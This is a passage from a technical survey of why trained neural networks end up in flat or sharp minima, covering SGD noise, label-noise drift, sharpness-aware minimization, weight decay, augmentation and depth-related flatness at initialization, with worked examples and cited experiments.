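If all the gᵢ are equally long, the average of |δ|² over the choice of example changes by

−η(2 − ηT) δᵀHδ.

The average squared distance therefore shrinks when T is below 2/η and grows when T is above it. With one example per step, the trace takes the place of the sharpness in the stability threshold. For batches of B randomly drawn examples, the same calculation shows that the minimum is stable if

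T/B + (1 − 1/B)λ < 2/η,

where λ is the sharpness. For example, take a minimum with a trace of 100 and a sharpness of 5, and a learning rate of 0.1, which gives a threshold of 20. Full-batch gradient descent can settle there. So can SGD with batches of 10, because the left side is 14.5, but SGD with single examples cannot.

Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025) give a related bound in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*. If training with randomly perturbed labels converges, the trace is at most of order 1/η. They note that for SGD in general, the penalty on sharpness also depends on the noise covariance.

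This is probably the best argument for crediting training with the many small eigenvalues. Single-example steps at a learning rate of 0.1 would limit the sum of the eigenvalues to 20, so a million of them could average at most 0.00002. The network with a million eigenvalues of 19 would therefore be unstable. The limit is much looser for realistic batches, since a batch of 256 could allow a sum of several thousand. It is also only an upper limit, so it doesn't favor one stable minimum over another. When a one-output network with more weights than training examples fits the data exactly, many of its eigenvalues are zero, however it was trained.

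### Drift along the valley

Noise can also move the weights gradually along a connected set of zero-loss solutions, without any jump between basins. This is clearest with label noise, which adds a fresh random error to the target at every step.

In the two-weight network, let the target be 1 + ε, where ε is σ or −σ with equal probability. Writing r = w₁w₂ − 1 − ε for the error against the noisy target, one step of gradient descent gives

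w₁ ← w₁ − ηrw₂

w₂ ← w₂ − ηrw₁.

Squaring both and subtracting shows how the imbalance between the weights changes:

w₁² − w₂² ← (1 − η²r²)(w₁² − w₂²).

For small steps, any error, positive or negative, shrinks the imbalance. Label noise keeps r² near σ² on average, so the imbalance decays over roughly 1/(η²σ²) steps. On the valley floor, the sharpness is √((w₁² − w₂²)² + 4), so it falls toward the intrinsic sharpness, 2, as the imbalance shrinks.

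Suppose training starts at (4, 0.25) with a learning rate of 0.01 and a target that jumps randomly between 0 and 2. The sharpness of the valley floor near the weights falls from 16.1 to about 5.9 after 10,000 steps, 2.8 after 20,000 and 2.1 after 30,000. Halving the learning rate makes the decline take about four times as long. With a fixed target of 1, r is zero and the weights stay at (4, 0.25).

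Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general result for networks of any depth and width whose output is smooth in the weights. SGD with label noise is attracted to a zero-error solution exactly when no nearby zero-error solution has a smaller average squared gradient of the output. At zero error, this average is proportional to the Hessian trace.

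Li and colleagues explain that gradient noise makes the weights jitter across the valley by an amount proportional to √η, where η is the learning rate. Third derivatives of the loss turn this jitter into a slow drift toward the wider part of the valley, as they do at the edge of stability. Here the jitter comes from noise, so the drift also occurs far below the stability threshold. Its speed is proportional to η², so moving a fixed distance takes on the order of η⁻² steps. The earlier analysis by Blanc and colleagues covered only η⁻¹·⁶ steps, during which the movement vanishes as η approaches zero.

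Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the theory to larger learning rates. They showed that label noise makes SGD behave as if it were minimizing

L + (ησ²/B) · R,

where each Hessian eigenvalue λ contributes λ/4 + ηλ²/16 + … to R. At small learning rates, R is a quarter of the Hessian trace. As the sharpness approaches 2/η, the largest eigenvalue dominates. The factor in front shows why a high learning rate and a small batch both strengthen the effect. Heavy-ball momentum of 0.9 makes it ten times as strong.

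They tested this on an 18-layer image classifier, using two starting points that already fitted the CIFAR-10 training set but generalized poorly. The first came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76 percent. They produced the second by first making the network memorize random labels, and its test accuracy was 48 percent. Training with random label flips at a probability of 0.2 brought the first network up to the accuracy of ordinary SGD and the second to within one percentage point of it. Both ended at flatter minima, and test accuracy correlated strongly with the Hessian trace.

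In these experiments the drift changed the function the network computed, whereas rebalancing weights leaves that function unchanged. Blanc and colleagues saw the same effect when they recovered a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error fell to zero with or without label noise, but test error reached zero only with it. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) reports a similar contrast in deeper matrix models, where label noise lowered the Hessian trace and led to much lower test loss than plain minibatch SGD.

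### Why ordinary batches differ

Ordinary minibatch noise, unlike label noise, disappears when the network fits every example exactly. Each example's gradient is then zero, so every batch gives a zero gradient and the weights stop moving.

*Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2024) compares how quickly different kinds of noise move the weights along a zero-loss set. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, takes about 1/(ησ²) steps, where η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the injected noise. Label noise takes about 1/(η²σ²) steps. With η = 0.01 and σ² = 0.1, that is roughly 1,000 steps for dropout and 100,000 for label noise. Minibatch noise alone produces no movement on either time scale.

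General gradient noise need not even reduce one fixed measure of sharpness. Damian and colleagues give an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever.

The label-noise results are therefore most relevant to ordinary training when the network cannot fit the data exactly. Blanc and colleagues point out that label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains each example twice, once with its label shifted up and once with it shifted down, so no network can fit both copies. They suggest that a large and difficult dataset might have a similar effect, but they do not prove it.

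### When noise makes the solution sharper

Xu and colleagues show that errors the network cannot fit can also push SGD toward sharper solutions. They study a linear network with D layers and labels

y = Vx + ε,

where V is the linear map to learn and ε is noise with covariance Σ. The noise may be new at every step or a fixed part of the data. Following earlier analyses of SGD, they assume that training minimizes

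average loss + (η/4) · average |batch gradient|².

The second term is zero at every minimum in full-batch training, but not in training with small batches and noisy labels. In that case, as the learning rate approaches zero, the term selects the global minimum where the gradients fluctuate least.

With a single output, this minimum is also the flattest, because the fluctuation is proportional to the Hessian trace. With several outputs, a different minimum may be the flattest, because the trace counts the sensitivity of every output equally, whereas the fluctuation gives more weight to outputs with noisier labels.

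A two-layer version of the model shows the effect. Let two independent inputs, each with variance 1, have themselves as targets. Each output i is the product of a first-layer weight bᵢ and a second-layer weight aᵢ, and all other weights are zero at the solution. For label noise with variances σ₁² and σ₂², and single-example batches,

trace = 2(a₁² + a₂² + b₁² + b₂²)

fluctuation = 2(σ₁²a₁² + σ₂²a₂²) + (σ₁² + σ₂²)(b₁² + b₂²).

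If the noise is equal, both are lowest when all four weights are 1, which gives a trace of 8. If the noise instead has a standard deviation of 10 on the first output and 0.1 on the second, a large a₂ adds little fluctuation because the second output's labels have almost no noise, but a large b₂ adds a lot because it feeds a hidden unit that also connects to the noisy first output. The minimum therefore has a₂² ≈ 71 and b₂² ≈ 0.014, and the trace is about 146.

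By the general theorem, every minimizer of this objective has the same Hessian eigenvalues. SGD should therefore reach the same sharpness from any initialization, as long as it converges to such a minimizer. That sharpness depends on the depth, the inputs, the map V and the label noise. It is the lowest possible only when the noise is equal and uncorrelated across outputs. Otherwise it is higher, and it has no upper limit. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the trace lies between c₁D√κ and c₂Dκ, where c₁ and c₂ depend on the data and the map.

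This means that noise can make the algorithm-chosen part of the sharpness large. It also fits the earlier label-noise theorems, which, as Xu and colleagues note, consider only one output. With one output, κ is always 1.

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on a three-layer linear network with two outputs and the same noise levels of 10 and 0.1. Their formula gives a trace of about 258, versus 12 for the flattest solution. Training reached the flattest value when the noise was equal, but the trace kept rising when it was unequal. The rise stopped when they switched partway through training from small batches to full-batch gradient descent. Because progressive sharpening also occurs in full-batch training, this is good evidence that batch noise caused the rise instead.

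Unequal label noise also produced sharper solutions in recurrent networks, small transformers, and two-layer ReLU networks, including one trained on MNIST. The result held for squared and cross-entropy loss. Sharpness increased with the imbalance in the noise and then leveled off. The researchers attribute the leveling off to runs too short to reach the sharpest minima. The experiments were small, and the transformer's feed-forward layer had only four hidden units.

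The theory keeps only the leading effect of a small learning rate and assumes reasonably stable training, so it does not cover the edge of stability. Xu and colleagues say high learning rates might suppress the sharpening. They also suggest language models may be prone to sharpening, because common function words are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs.

### A bias toward flatness in another metric

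Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, defend the older view that SGD favors flat minima. They answer the rescaling objection with a measure they call Riemannian sharpness,

Tr(G⁻¹H),

where G is the Fisher information matrix. Rescaling the weights changes G and H in ways that cancel out.

They trained a small network on MNIST for 20 epochs and another on CIFAR-10 for 30, with a learning rate of 0.01. The table gives averages over three runs.

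| Dataset | Batch size | Riemannian sharpness | Hessian trace | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 388 | 0.8 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 128 | 12,285 | 24.6 | 98.1% |
| MNIST | 512 | 71,656 | 143.7 | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 128,412 | 299 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 386,247 | 826 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 802,797 | 1,659 | 76.6% |

Larger batches gave sharper solutions on both datasets, but the learning rate was the same for every batch size, and the smallest batch got 16 times as many steps as the largest (about 37,500 versus 2,360 on MNIST). Both problems also affected the early large-batch work. With cross-entropy, sharpness drops late in training, and it was still falling when the large-batch run reported in detail ended. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how far training had progressed.

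The new metric adds little in these comparisons. On MNIST, Riemannian sharpness is close to 500 times the Hessian trace at every batch size, so it ranks the solutions the same way. The experiments use a diagonal estimate of G with a small constant, added to avoid division by zero, that may dominate the result. Like the other measures that are unchanged by rescaling, the exact metric could not detect the drift in the two-weight network.

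The choice of metric matters more when comparing SGD with Adam. On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128, Adam's solution was flatter than SGD's by Riemannian sharpness (226,738 compared with 386,247) but sharper by Hessian trace (1,158 compared with 826). Adam's test accuracy was slightly lower (79.4 percent compared with 80.3 percent). On MNIST at the same batch size, Adam's solution was flatter by both measures.

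The theory does not support the stronger claims either. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that, in their approximation, the probability of a basin depends only on H, and that G enters through an algebraic rewriting. As in the heat theory, η/B cancels out when basins are compared, so the theorem does not predict the batch-size effect. Their generalization bound, as printed, also gets looser as Riemannian sharpness falls, but they conclude the opposite.

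The diagonals of the gradient-noise covariance and the Fisher matrix were nearly proportional, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. This supports the assumption, which the label-noise theory also uses, that noise is strongest in directions of high curvature.

### What noise can account for

The theories apply under different conditions, and few training runs satisfy all of them.

| Mechanism | Learning rate | Fit to the training data | Effect |
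|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from basins | small | separate basins | more time in flatter basins |
| Stability with small batches | any fixed value | exact on every example | upper limit on a trace-like quantity |
| Drift with label noise | near zero, or any value safely below the stability threshold | near-exact on the clean labels | lower Hessian trace |
| Minimal fluctuation | near zero | labels contain noise the network cannot fit | less gradient fluctuation, sometimes with more sharpness |

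Gradient noise helps determine which of the existing solutions training reaches. Theory and experiments both strongly support the claim that persistent label noise lowers the Hessian trace when the noise is equal across outputs. When it is unequal, the same process can raise the trace. If the network fits its data exactly, ordinary batch noise can make sharp minima unstable, but it disappears at the minima that remain stable.

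Noise does not create the valley along which the weights drift. In the two-weight network, the direction along the valley is flat even without noise, and label noise lowers the sharpness to 2 but no further. The batch-size experiments are weaker evidence than the label-noise experiments because changing the batch size usually also changes the number of steps.

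## Regularizers: sharpness-aware training, weight decay and data augmentation

Learning rate and batch size affect sharpness as a side effect. People add regularizers to get a better solution, and several have a reputation for producing flat minima. Sharpness-aware minimization is the most direct, since it is explicitly designed to find flat minima.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in 2021. It replaces the loss at the current weights with the worst loss nearby:

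minimize over w the maximum of L(w + ε) over all ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

At a minimum with sharpness λ, the worst point within a radius ρ is about ½λρ² higher. Of two equally good minima, this objective therefore favors the flatter one. Finding the exact worst point is too expensive, so SAM assumes that it lies straight uphill. Each update has two steps:

ε = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

w ← w − η∇L(w + ε).

The algorithm computes the second gradient at the uphill point but applies it to the original weights. It needs two gradients per update, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

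At weights (1.92, 0.56), the two-weight network outputs 1.075, slightly above the target of 1. The learning rate and the radius are both 0.1. SAM first steps uphill along the gradient, in the direction (0.28, 0.96), to (1.948, 0.656), where the output is 1.278. It then applies the gradient from that point, (0.182, 0.541), to the original weights, which moves them to (1.902, 0.506). Plain gradient descent would have moved them to (1.916, 0.546). SAM reduces the imbalance w₁² − w₂² by 0.35 percent in this step, compared with 0.006 percent for gradient descent.

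Near the valley floor, SAM shrinks the imbalance by a fraction of about 2ηρ² per step. With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the imbalance falls to 37 percent of its starting value in about 5,000 steps, half as many as in the earlier label-noise example.

Kwon and colleagues' variant, ASAM, is based on adaptive sharpness, so in the two-weight network it does not favor (1, 1) over (10, 0.1).

### Does SAM find flatter minima?

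In image classifiers, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) quickly finds flatter minima than SGD. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SGD and switched to SAM at various points. They kept the starting weights, batch order and total number of epochs the same. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness, dropped substantially even when SAM ran for only the last few epochs. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, one to five epochs of SAM at the end gave about the same test error as SAM throughout. Using SAM only early in training had little effect on either sharpness or test error.

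Zhou and colleagues explain this as an escape followed by convergence. Their theory uses a simplified SAM that moves uphill by ρ∇L instead of a fixed distance. On a quadratic with curvature λ, this version gives

w ← (1 − ηλ(1 + ρλ))w,

so a minimum is stable only if λ(1 + ρλ) is below 2/η. With η and ρ both 0.1, the stability threshold falls from 20 to 10. A minimum with a sharpness of 15 can hold gradient descent, but the weights leave it exponentially fast after the switch to SAM. They then settle at a flatter point in the same valley.

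This is good evidence that training choices control the largest eigenvalue, since sharpness can change within a few epochs while the network and data stay the same. It also fits the view that SAM selects among flat directions that already exist, because the weights stay in the valley that SGD reached.

The results of these experiments are not guaranteed to hold in general. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) proves that SAM can converge to a sharp minimum even when some solution lies at the center of a ball where the loss is exactly zero. The proof applies to smooth convex losses, in which every local minimum is a global one.

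An example with a single weight shows how SAM can stop near the edge of a flat region instead of moving further in. Suppose the loss is zero for w ≤ 0 and ½w² for w > 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a radius of 0.5, SAM moves a positive weight left until it reaches or passes zero. The gradient there is zero, so the weight stops, at most 0.05 past the edge. The loss still rises to at least 0.1 within the radius, whereas at w = −0.5 it would not rise at all. An idealized algorithm that found the true worst point within the radius would keep moving left. SAM stops because it approximates that point by stepping uphill along the gradient, and a zero gradient gives it no direction. This failure may be uncommon in practice, because minibatch gradients in a real network rarely vanish completely.

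A flat minimum does not guarantee good generalization. Schliserman and colleagues constructed problems in which an idealized version of SAM finds a flat minimum with a large error on new data, while ordinary gradient descent generalizes well. These problems require exponentially more weights than training examples, and particular learning rates and radii. The researchers stress that the constructions are worst cases and do not show that SAM usually does worse.

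Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found a similar problem in two-layer ReLU networks. An input is a list of d values, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. With somewhat more than d training examples, all the flattest solutions generalize if the hidden units have no bias (a constant added to a unit's input).

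When the network has biases, some of the flattest solutions only memorize the training data. In these solutions, each hidden unit responds to one training example, and the network is wrong on every other input. A bias makes this possible because it can restrict a unit to a single corner of the cube of inputs, whereas a unit without a bias responds to about half of the corners. Other solutions are equally flat and make no errors, but SAM failed to find a solution that generalized in the experiments.

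In a network with a simplified form of layer normalization, which rescales the hidden signals for each input, some of the flattest solutions still memorized the training data. SAM nevertheless found a solution that generalized. Wen and colleagues conclude that SAM must do something besides minimize sharpness.

### Weight decay

Weight decay penalizes the squared size of the weights, so each step also shrinks every weight slightly. In the two-weight network, the loss becomes

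½(1 − w₁w₂)² + ½μ(w₁² + w₂²),

where μ is the strength of the penalty. On the valley floor, w₁² + w₂² is the sharpness, so penalizing the size of the weights also penalizes sharpness. For μ between 0 and 1, setting both derivatives to zero gives w₁ = w₂ = √(1 − μ), or the same point with both signs reversed. With μ = 0.01, both weights are 0.995 and the output is 0.99. The penalty has replaced the whole valley with two minima, each beside one of the flattest minima of the original loss.

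The penalized loss has curvatures of 2 − 2μ and 2μ at these points, so the direction that was flat now has a curvature of 0.02. The imbalance shrinks by a fraction of about 2ημ per step. In this network, SAM with radius ρ therefore balances the weights about as fast as weight decay of strength ρ².

Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the analysis to deeper linear networks. For a chain of D single weights and a target y, their loss is

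(y − w_D···w₁)² + (c/D)(w₁² + … + w_D²),

where c is the strength of the penalty. Every best solution has weights of the same magnitude w. Unless the penalty is so strong that the best output is zero, all these solutions also have the same Hessian eigenvalues: D − 1 of them equal 4c/D, and the other is

2Dw^(2D−2) + 4c/D − 2c.

(These values are double those in the two-weight example because the loss has no factor ½.) With weight decay, then, all training algorithms that reach a best solution end with the same sharpness. As c approaches zero, these solutions approach the flattest minima of the unpenalized loss.

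Too strong a penalty drives the output to zero. With three layers and a target of 1, the best output falls gradually to 0.5 as the penalty strength c rises to about 1.19, then drops abruptly to zero.

Kamber and Parhi prove that when each layer is a full matrix, almost every target has only one best input-output map. Each layer also has the same overall size at every best solution. They give a lower bound on the Hessian trace but do not prove that all the best solutions are equally sharp.

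Weight decay favors solutions with small weights, which are not always the flattest. In Matveev and colleagues' single-example model, weak weight decay would favor the smallest-norm solution over the flattest one. Normalization layers, which cancel the scale of the preceding weights, also change how weight decay works.

### Weight averaging and dropout

Weight averaging builds the final network by averaging the weights from several points late in training. If the weights have been swinging between the walls of a valley, their average lies nearer the middle. In a curved valley, averaging can also lower the sharpness. For example, in a model that multiplies two weights to reach a target output of 1, the minima (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.25) both have a sharpness of 2.20. Their average, (1.025, 1.025), has a sharpness of 2.15 and a loss of only 0.001. But the points have to be close together, because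 the average of distant minima such as (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) gives an output of 4.5.

Some of the evidence that averaging finds flatter minima comes from plots of the loss along two directions in weight space. Mason-Williams and colleagues warn that such plots can show a broader basin even when rescaling-invariant measures of sharpness have increased.

Dropout trains the network under random disturbances, which should favor regions where the loss is less sensitive to them. If dropout multiplies the hidden signal in the two-weight network by a random factor with mean 1 and variance σ², it adds ½σ²(w₁w₂)² to the average loss. This term lowers the output slightly, but it doesn't balance the weights because it is the same everywhere on the valley floor. With more hidden units, dropout discourages the network from relying heavily on any one of them. This changes which solution training selects,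 but not necessarily the raw sharpness.

### Regularized networks that end up sharper

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its examples, such as cropped or mirrored images. Unlike SAM, it is not designed to find flat minima, but many researchers expect anything that improves generalization to lead to flatter ones.

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this expectation for augmentation, weight decay and SAM. They trained a ResNet, a VGG network and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also fine-tuned pretrained ResNet and VGG networks on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Every training condition ran for 100 epochs with each of ten random seeds, and conditions with the same seed had the same starting weights and data order.

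The table gives the ResNet's averages on CIFAR-10 for three measures of sharpness: the Fisher–Rao norm, the relative flatness of the final layer, and the average change in loss under 100 small random perturbations of the weights. For all three, a higher value means a sharper solution.

| Training | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness | Loss change under perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
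| No regularizer | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 | 0.000014 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 | 0.000034 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 | 0.000058 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.127 | 89 | 0.000087 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 | 0.19 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 | 0.13 |

The unregularized network was the flattest on every measure and had the lowest accuracy. The network with augmentation and SAM also did better on corrupted images, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Weight decay made little difference to accuracy, perhaps because the runs were short. Weight decay at these settings would reduce the imbalance in the two-weight network by less than 20 percent.

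The VGG and ViT networks mostly followed the same pattern on both CIFAR datasets. Augmentation raised the ViT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.0 to 72.4 percent and its relative flatness (higher values mean a sharper minimum) from 347 to 38,466. But sharpness and accuracy did not always rise together. SAM alone made the ViT sharper and slightly less accurate (60.0 percent). On TinyImageNet, SAM raised the ResNet's accuracy from 50.3 to 53.7 percent while lowering its Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427.

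The flatness hypothesis held up better in comparisons between unregularized networks. Raising the learning rate tenfold and halving the batch size cut the ResNet's Fisher–Rao norm on CIFAR-10 from 0.032 to 0.003 and raised its accuracy from 72.0 to 85.0 percent. Adding regularizers at the new settings then made the network sharper but improved its accuracy further. Flatter networks can therefore generalize better when the learning rate changes but worse when the regularizer changes. Pooling such runs can hide or reverse either trend, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

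Varying SAM's radius also showed no simple relationship between flatness and accuracy. The smallest radius, 0.0025, produced a slightly flatter and more accurate ResNet than training without SAM. Accuracy peaked at 83.5 percent with a radius of 0.25, where relative flatness was about 140 times the baseline value. With a radius of 0.5, the Fisher–Rao norm was even higher but accuracy fell to 62.9 percent.

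### Why the regularized networks measured sharper

The largest Hessian eigenvalue fell in Zhou and colleagues' 2024 experiments, but Mason-Williams and colleagues did not measure it, so the two sets of results do not necessarily contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues also used standard data augmentation throughout, so the closest comparison in Mason-Williams and colleagues' results is between augmentation with and without SAM. Adding SAM to augmentation raised the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness. The loss change under perturbation fell from 0.19 to 0.13 on augmented images but rose from 0.016 to 0.020 on the original images. Whether SAM flattened these networks therefore depends on the measure and on whether it is computed on the augmented or the original images.

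More seriously, the networks had not fitted their data equally well. Once predictions are confident, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's output is roughly proportional to the remaining loss. The unregularized ResNet had a training loss of about 0.0001 on CIFAR-10. With augmentation, its training accuracy was about 99 percent. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so the average loss was at least 0.007, 70 times as high. Relative flatness was 84 times as high, so the difference in loss might explain most of the increase. The difference in fit was even larger for the ViT, whose training accuracy was 100 percent without augmentation and about 74 percent with it.

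This objection is weaker for SAM and weight decay alone, because those ResNets also reached 100 percent training accuracy. But their sharpness was only about two to four times the baseline, and a similar difference in the remaining loss could explain that.

Mason-Williams and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that sharpness reflects the function a network has learned. Augmentation requires the network to classify many more versions of each image correctly, and a more tightly constrained function may need a sharper solution. In terms of the earlier split, the intrinsic sharpness would rise, regardless of which solutions the algorithm tends to find. In the two-weight network, for example, changing the target from 1 to y makes the lowest possible sharpness 2|y|.

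Their best evidence for this comes from a small network that separates points on two concentric circles. As they moved the circles closer together, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness both increased. Every network still classified all the training and test points correctly, so memorization cannot explain the increase. However, training always lasted 300 epochs, so the harder tasks may have ended with a higher loss.

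They also trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with between 0 and 100 percent of the labels randomized. This comparison is better controlled because all the networks reached 100 percent training accuracy with nearly the same training loss. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.031 to 283, but they computed it with the correct labels, which the networks trained on random labels had not fitted. Much of the increase may therefore come from large errors instead of sharpness at a minimum. Relative flatness, which rose only from 34 to 47, is more informative here because the final layer's Hessian under cross-entropy does not depend on the labels. This increase supports the idea that a harder function leads to a sharper solution, but it is tiny compared with the 84-fold increase under augmentation.

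Mason-Williams and colleagues say that the causal relationship between regularizer, function and sharpness remains unresolved, but their experiments show that a regularizer can improve generalization without lowering these measures of sharpness. Testing whether it also makes the minima themselves sharper would require comparing networks at the same training loss, as Matveev and colleagues did for learning rates.

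## How stacking layers flattens the loss at initialization

Learning rates, batch sizes and regularizers act during training, but some flatness exists before the first step. In a layered network, every derivative of the loss contains a product of weights from other layers, and a long product of random numbers is usually tiny. A deep, narrow network can therefore start in a region where the loss barely changes in any direction.

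### A chain of single weights

The simplest case extends the two-weight network to a chain of D weights. For an input of 1, the output is p = w₁w₂···w_D, and with a target of 1 the loss is L = ½(1 − p)². Its second derivatives are

∂²L/∂wⱼ² = (p/wⱼ)²

∂²L/∂wⱼ∂wₖ = (2p − 1) · p/(wⱼwₖ).

Here p/wⱼ is the product of all the weights except wⱼ, and p/(wⱼwₖ) is the product of all except wⱼ and wₖ. With only two weights, the second product is empty and equals 1, so the curvature stays large even near the origin. Each further layer adds a weight to this product, which shrinks it when the weights are small. If every weight is 0.1, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 0.99 with two weights, 0.1 with three and about 10⁻⁸ with ten.

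Standard initialization schemes use larger weights to prevent this. They choose the variance of the weights so that the average squared signal stays the same from layer to layer. For layers of width n, the variance is 1/n in Xavier initialization, which suits linear layers, and 2/n in He initialization, which suits ReLUs.

*Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods* (Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues, 2021) shows why the signal in a narrow network typically still shrinks with depth when its average size stays constant. The average stays constant only because the layers' factors occasionally multiply to a very large product. Suppose each layer multiplies the signal by either 1.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but a typical long product contains about as many of one as the other, and each pair multiplies the signal by 0.19, so the product shrinks.

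For weights drawn uniformly between −τ and τ, the average of ln|w| is ln τ − 1, so the size of p in a long chain is typically about (τ/e)^D. Xavier initialization corresponds to τ = √3, so each layer typically multiplies the size of p by about 0.64. The table shows the effect for 64 layers.

| τ | Mean square of p | Mean size of p | Median size of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| √3 | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
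| 2 | 10⁸ | 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| e | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10⁸ | 1.4 |

With τ = √3, only about one chain in 125,000 has an output of size 1 or more, and these chains contribute almost all of the mean square. A larger τ can stabilize the mean size or the median instead, but then the mean square explodes.

The curvature shrinks along with the output. Orvieto and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the gradient and the off-diagonal Hessian entries shrink with depth at the rate

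exp(−(D − 1)(1 − ln τ)),

and that the diagonal entries shrink at the square of this rate. For τ = √3 and 64 layers, the two rates give about 5 × 10⁻¹³ and 2 × 10⁻²⁵, ignoring constants. No eigenvalue can exceed the largest sum of absolute values in a row of the Hessian, so the sharpness is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

The Hessian's diagonal entries are much smaller than its off-diagonal entries, so its eigenvalues nearly cancel when added together. Some of them must therefore be negative, which means the chain starts on a plateau shaped like a very shallow saddle.

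### A plateau that slows training

Orvieto and colleagues treat this plateau as an obstacle to training because the gradients and the negative curvature are both tiny. Strong negative curvature would quickly carry the weights away from a saddle, even with small gradients.

If all the weights in the chain start at the same value w₀, training with very small steps needs a time of at least

(w₀^(2−D) − 1)/(D − 2)

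to reach the solution at w = 1. For w₀ = 0.64 and a learning rate of 0.1, that is about 40 steps with ten layers and more than 10¹¹ steps with 64.

Training speed here depends heavily on the optimizer. RMSprop, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients as Adam does, solved the chain in a number of steps that did not depend on depth. Adding random noise to gradient descent helped, but it was still orders of magnitude slower than RMSprop. Similarly, RMSprop trained a ReLU network with 128 layers of 32 units on small images of clothing, while SGD had difficulty leaving the plateau. Orvieto and colleagues suggest that this is partly why adaptive optimizers became popular.

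The plateau at initialization is weak evidence about the flatness of trained networks. The loss there is still high, and a network that stays there has learned nothing. The curvature also changes greatly once the network leaves. Even the flattest minimum of the 64-weight chain has a sharpness of 64, roughly a trillion times the sharpness at initialization.

### Width against depth

In a wider network, a signal travels along many paths, and the random variations across paths partly average out. For a linear network with Gaussian weights and Xavier initialization, the typical squared length of the signal after D layers of width n is about e^(−D/n) times its starting value. With 64 layers, this factor is 0.37 at a width of 64 and about 0.0003 at a width of 8.

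The flattening therefore depends on the ratio of depth to width. Orvieto and colleagues prove that the standard schemes keep both the mean and the median of the squared signal stable if the width grows at least in proportion to the depth. For widths that grow more slowly, they rely on simulations. When the width of a ReLU network was the square root of its depth, both the gradient and the Hessian entries shrank as layers were added, whereas in wide networks they stayed stable.

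Widening a network does not always prevent its curvature from vanishing. An older initialization scheme used a weight variance of 1/(3n), which makes the signal shrink in linear networks of any width. The expected size of the Hessian's off-diagonal blocks then falls as 3^(−D/2), a drop by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁵ over 64 layers. In convolutional networks on 7-by-7-pixel images, the curvature vanished even when the width grew in proportion to the depth. Padding the image edges with zeros caused part of this loss of curvature, and a different kind of padding reduced it.

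Modern architectures use skip connections and normalization, which together stop the gradient and curvature from vanishing. When Orvieto and colleagues removed both from a standard image network, the curvature again vanished with depth. Because these components largely eliminate the plateau, it cannot explain why today's trained networks are flat.

### Flat in most directions, very sharp in a few

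Wide networks are also flat at initialization in another sense that is more relevant to trained networks. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* derives the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix for wide networks with random weights. With squared loss, this matrix equals the Hessian at a solution that fits the data exactly. At initialization, the Hessian also contains a term that depends on the network's errors and can be negative.

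For a network with a fixed number of layers and width n, the average eigenvalue is proportional to 1/n and the largest is proportional to n, so widening the network makes the average direction flatter but the steepest one steeper. The number of eigenvalues above any fixed positive value grows at most in proportion to n, while the number of weights grows as n².

The formulas in the paper give the following values for ReLU networks with one output, 1,000 random inputs, 1,000 units in each hidden layer, He initialization and unlimited data. The first row is for a linear model with no hidden layers.

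| Layers of weights | Average eigenvalue | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Stability threshold reached at learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 3,000 | 690 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 10,000 | 3,200 | 0.0006 |

The linear model has no flat directions. Adding hidden layers triples the trace in the second row but spreads it over about two million weights instead of 1,000, so the average eigenvalue becomes tiny. No optimizer has run yet, so this flatness comes from the layers, which supports the architectural explanation. However, the layers also raise the sharpness several hundredfold.

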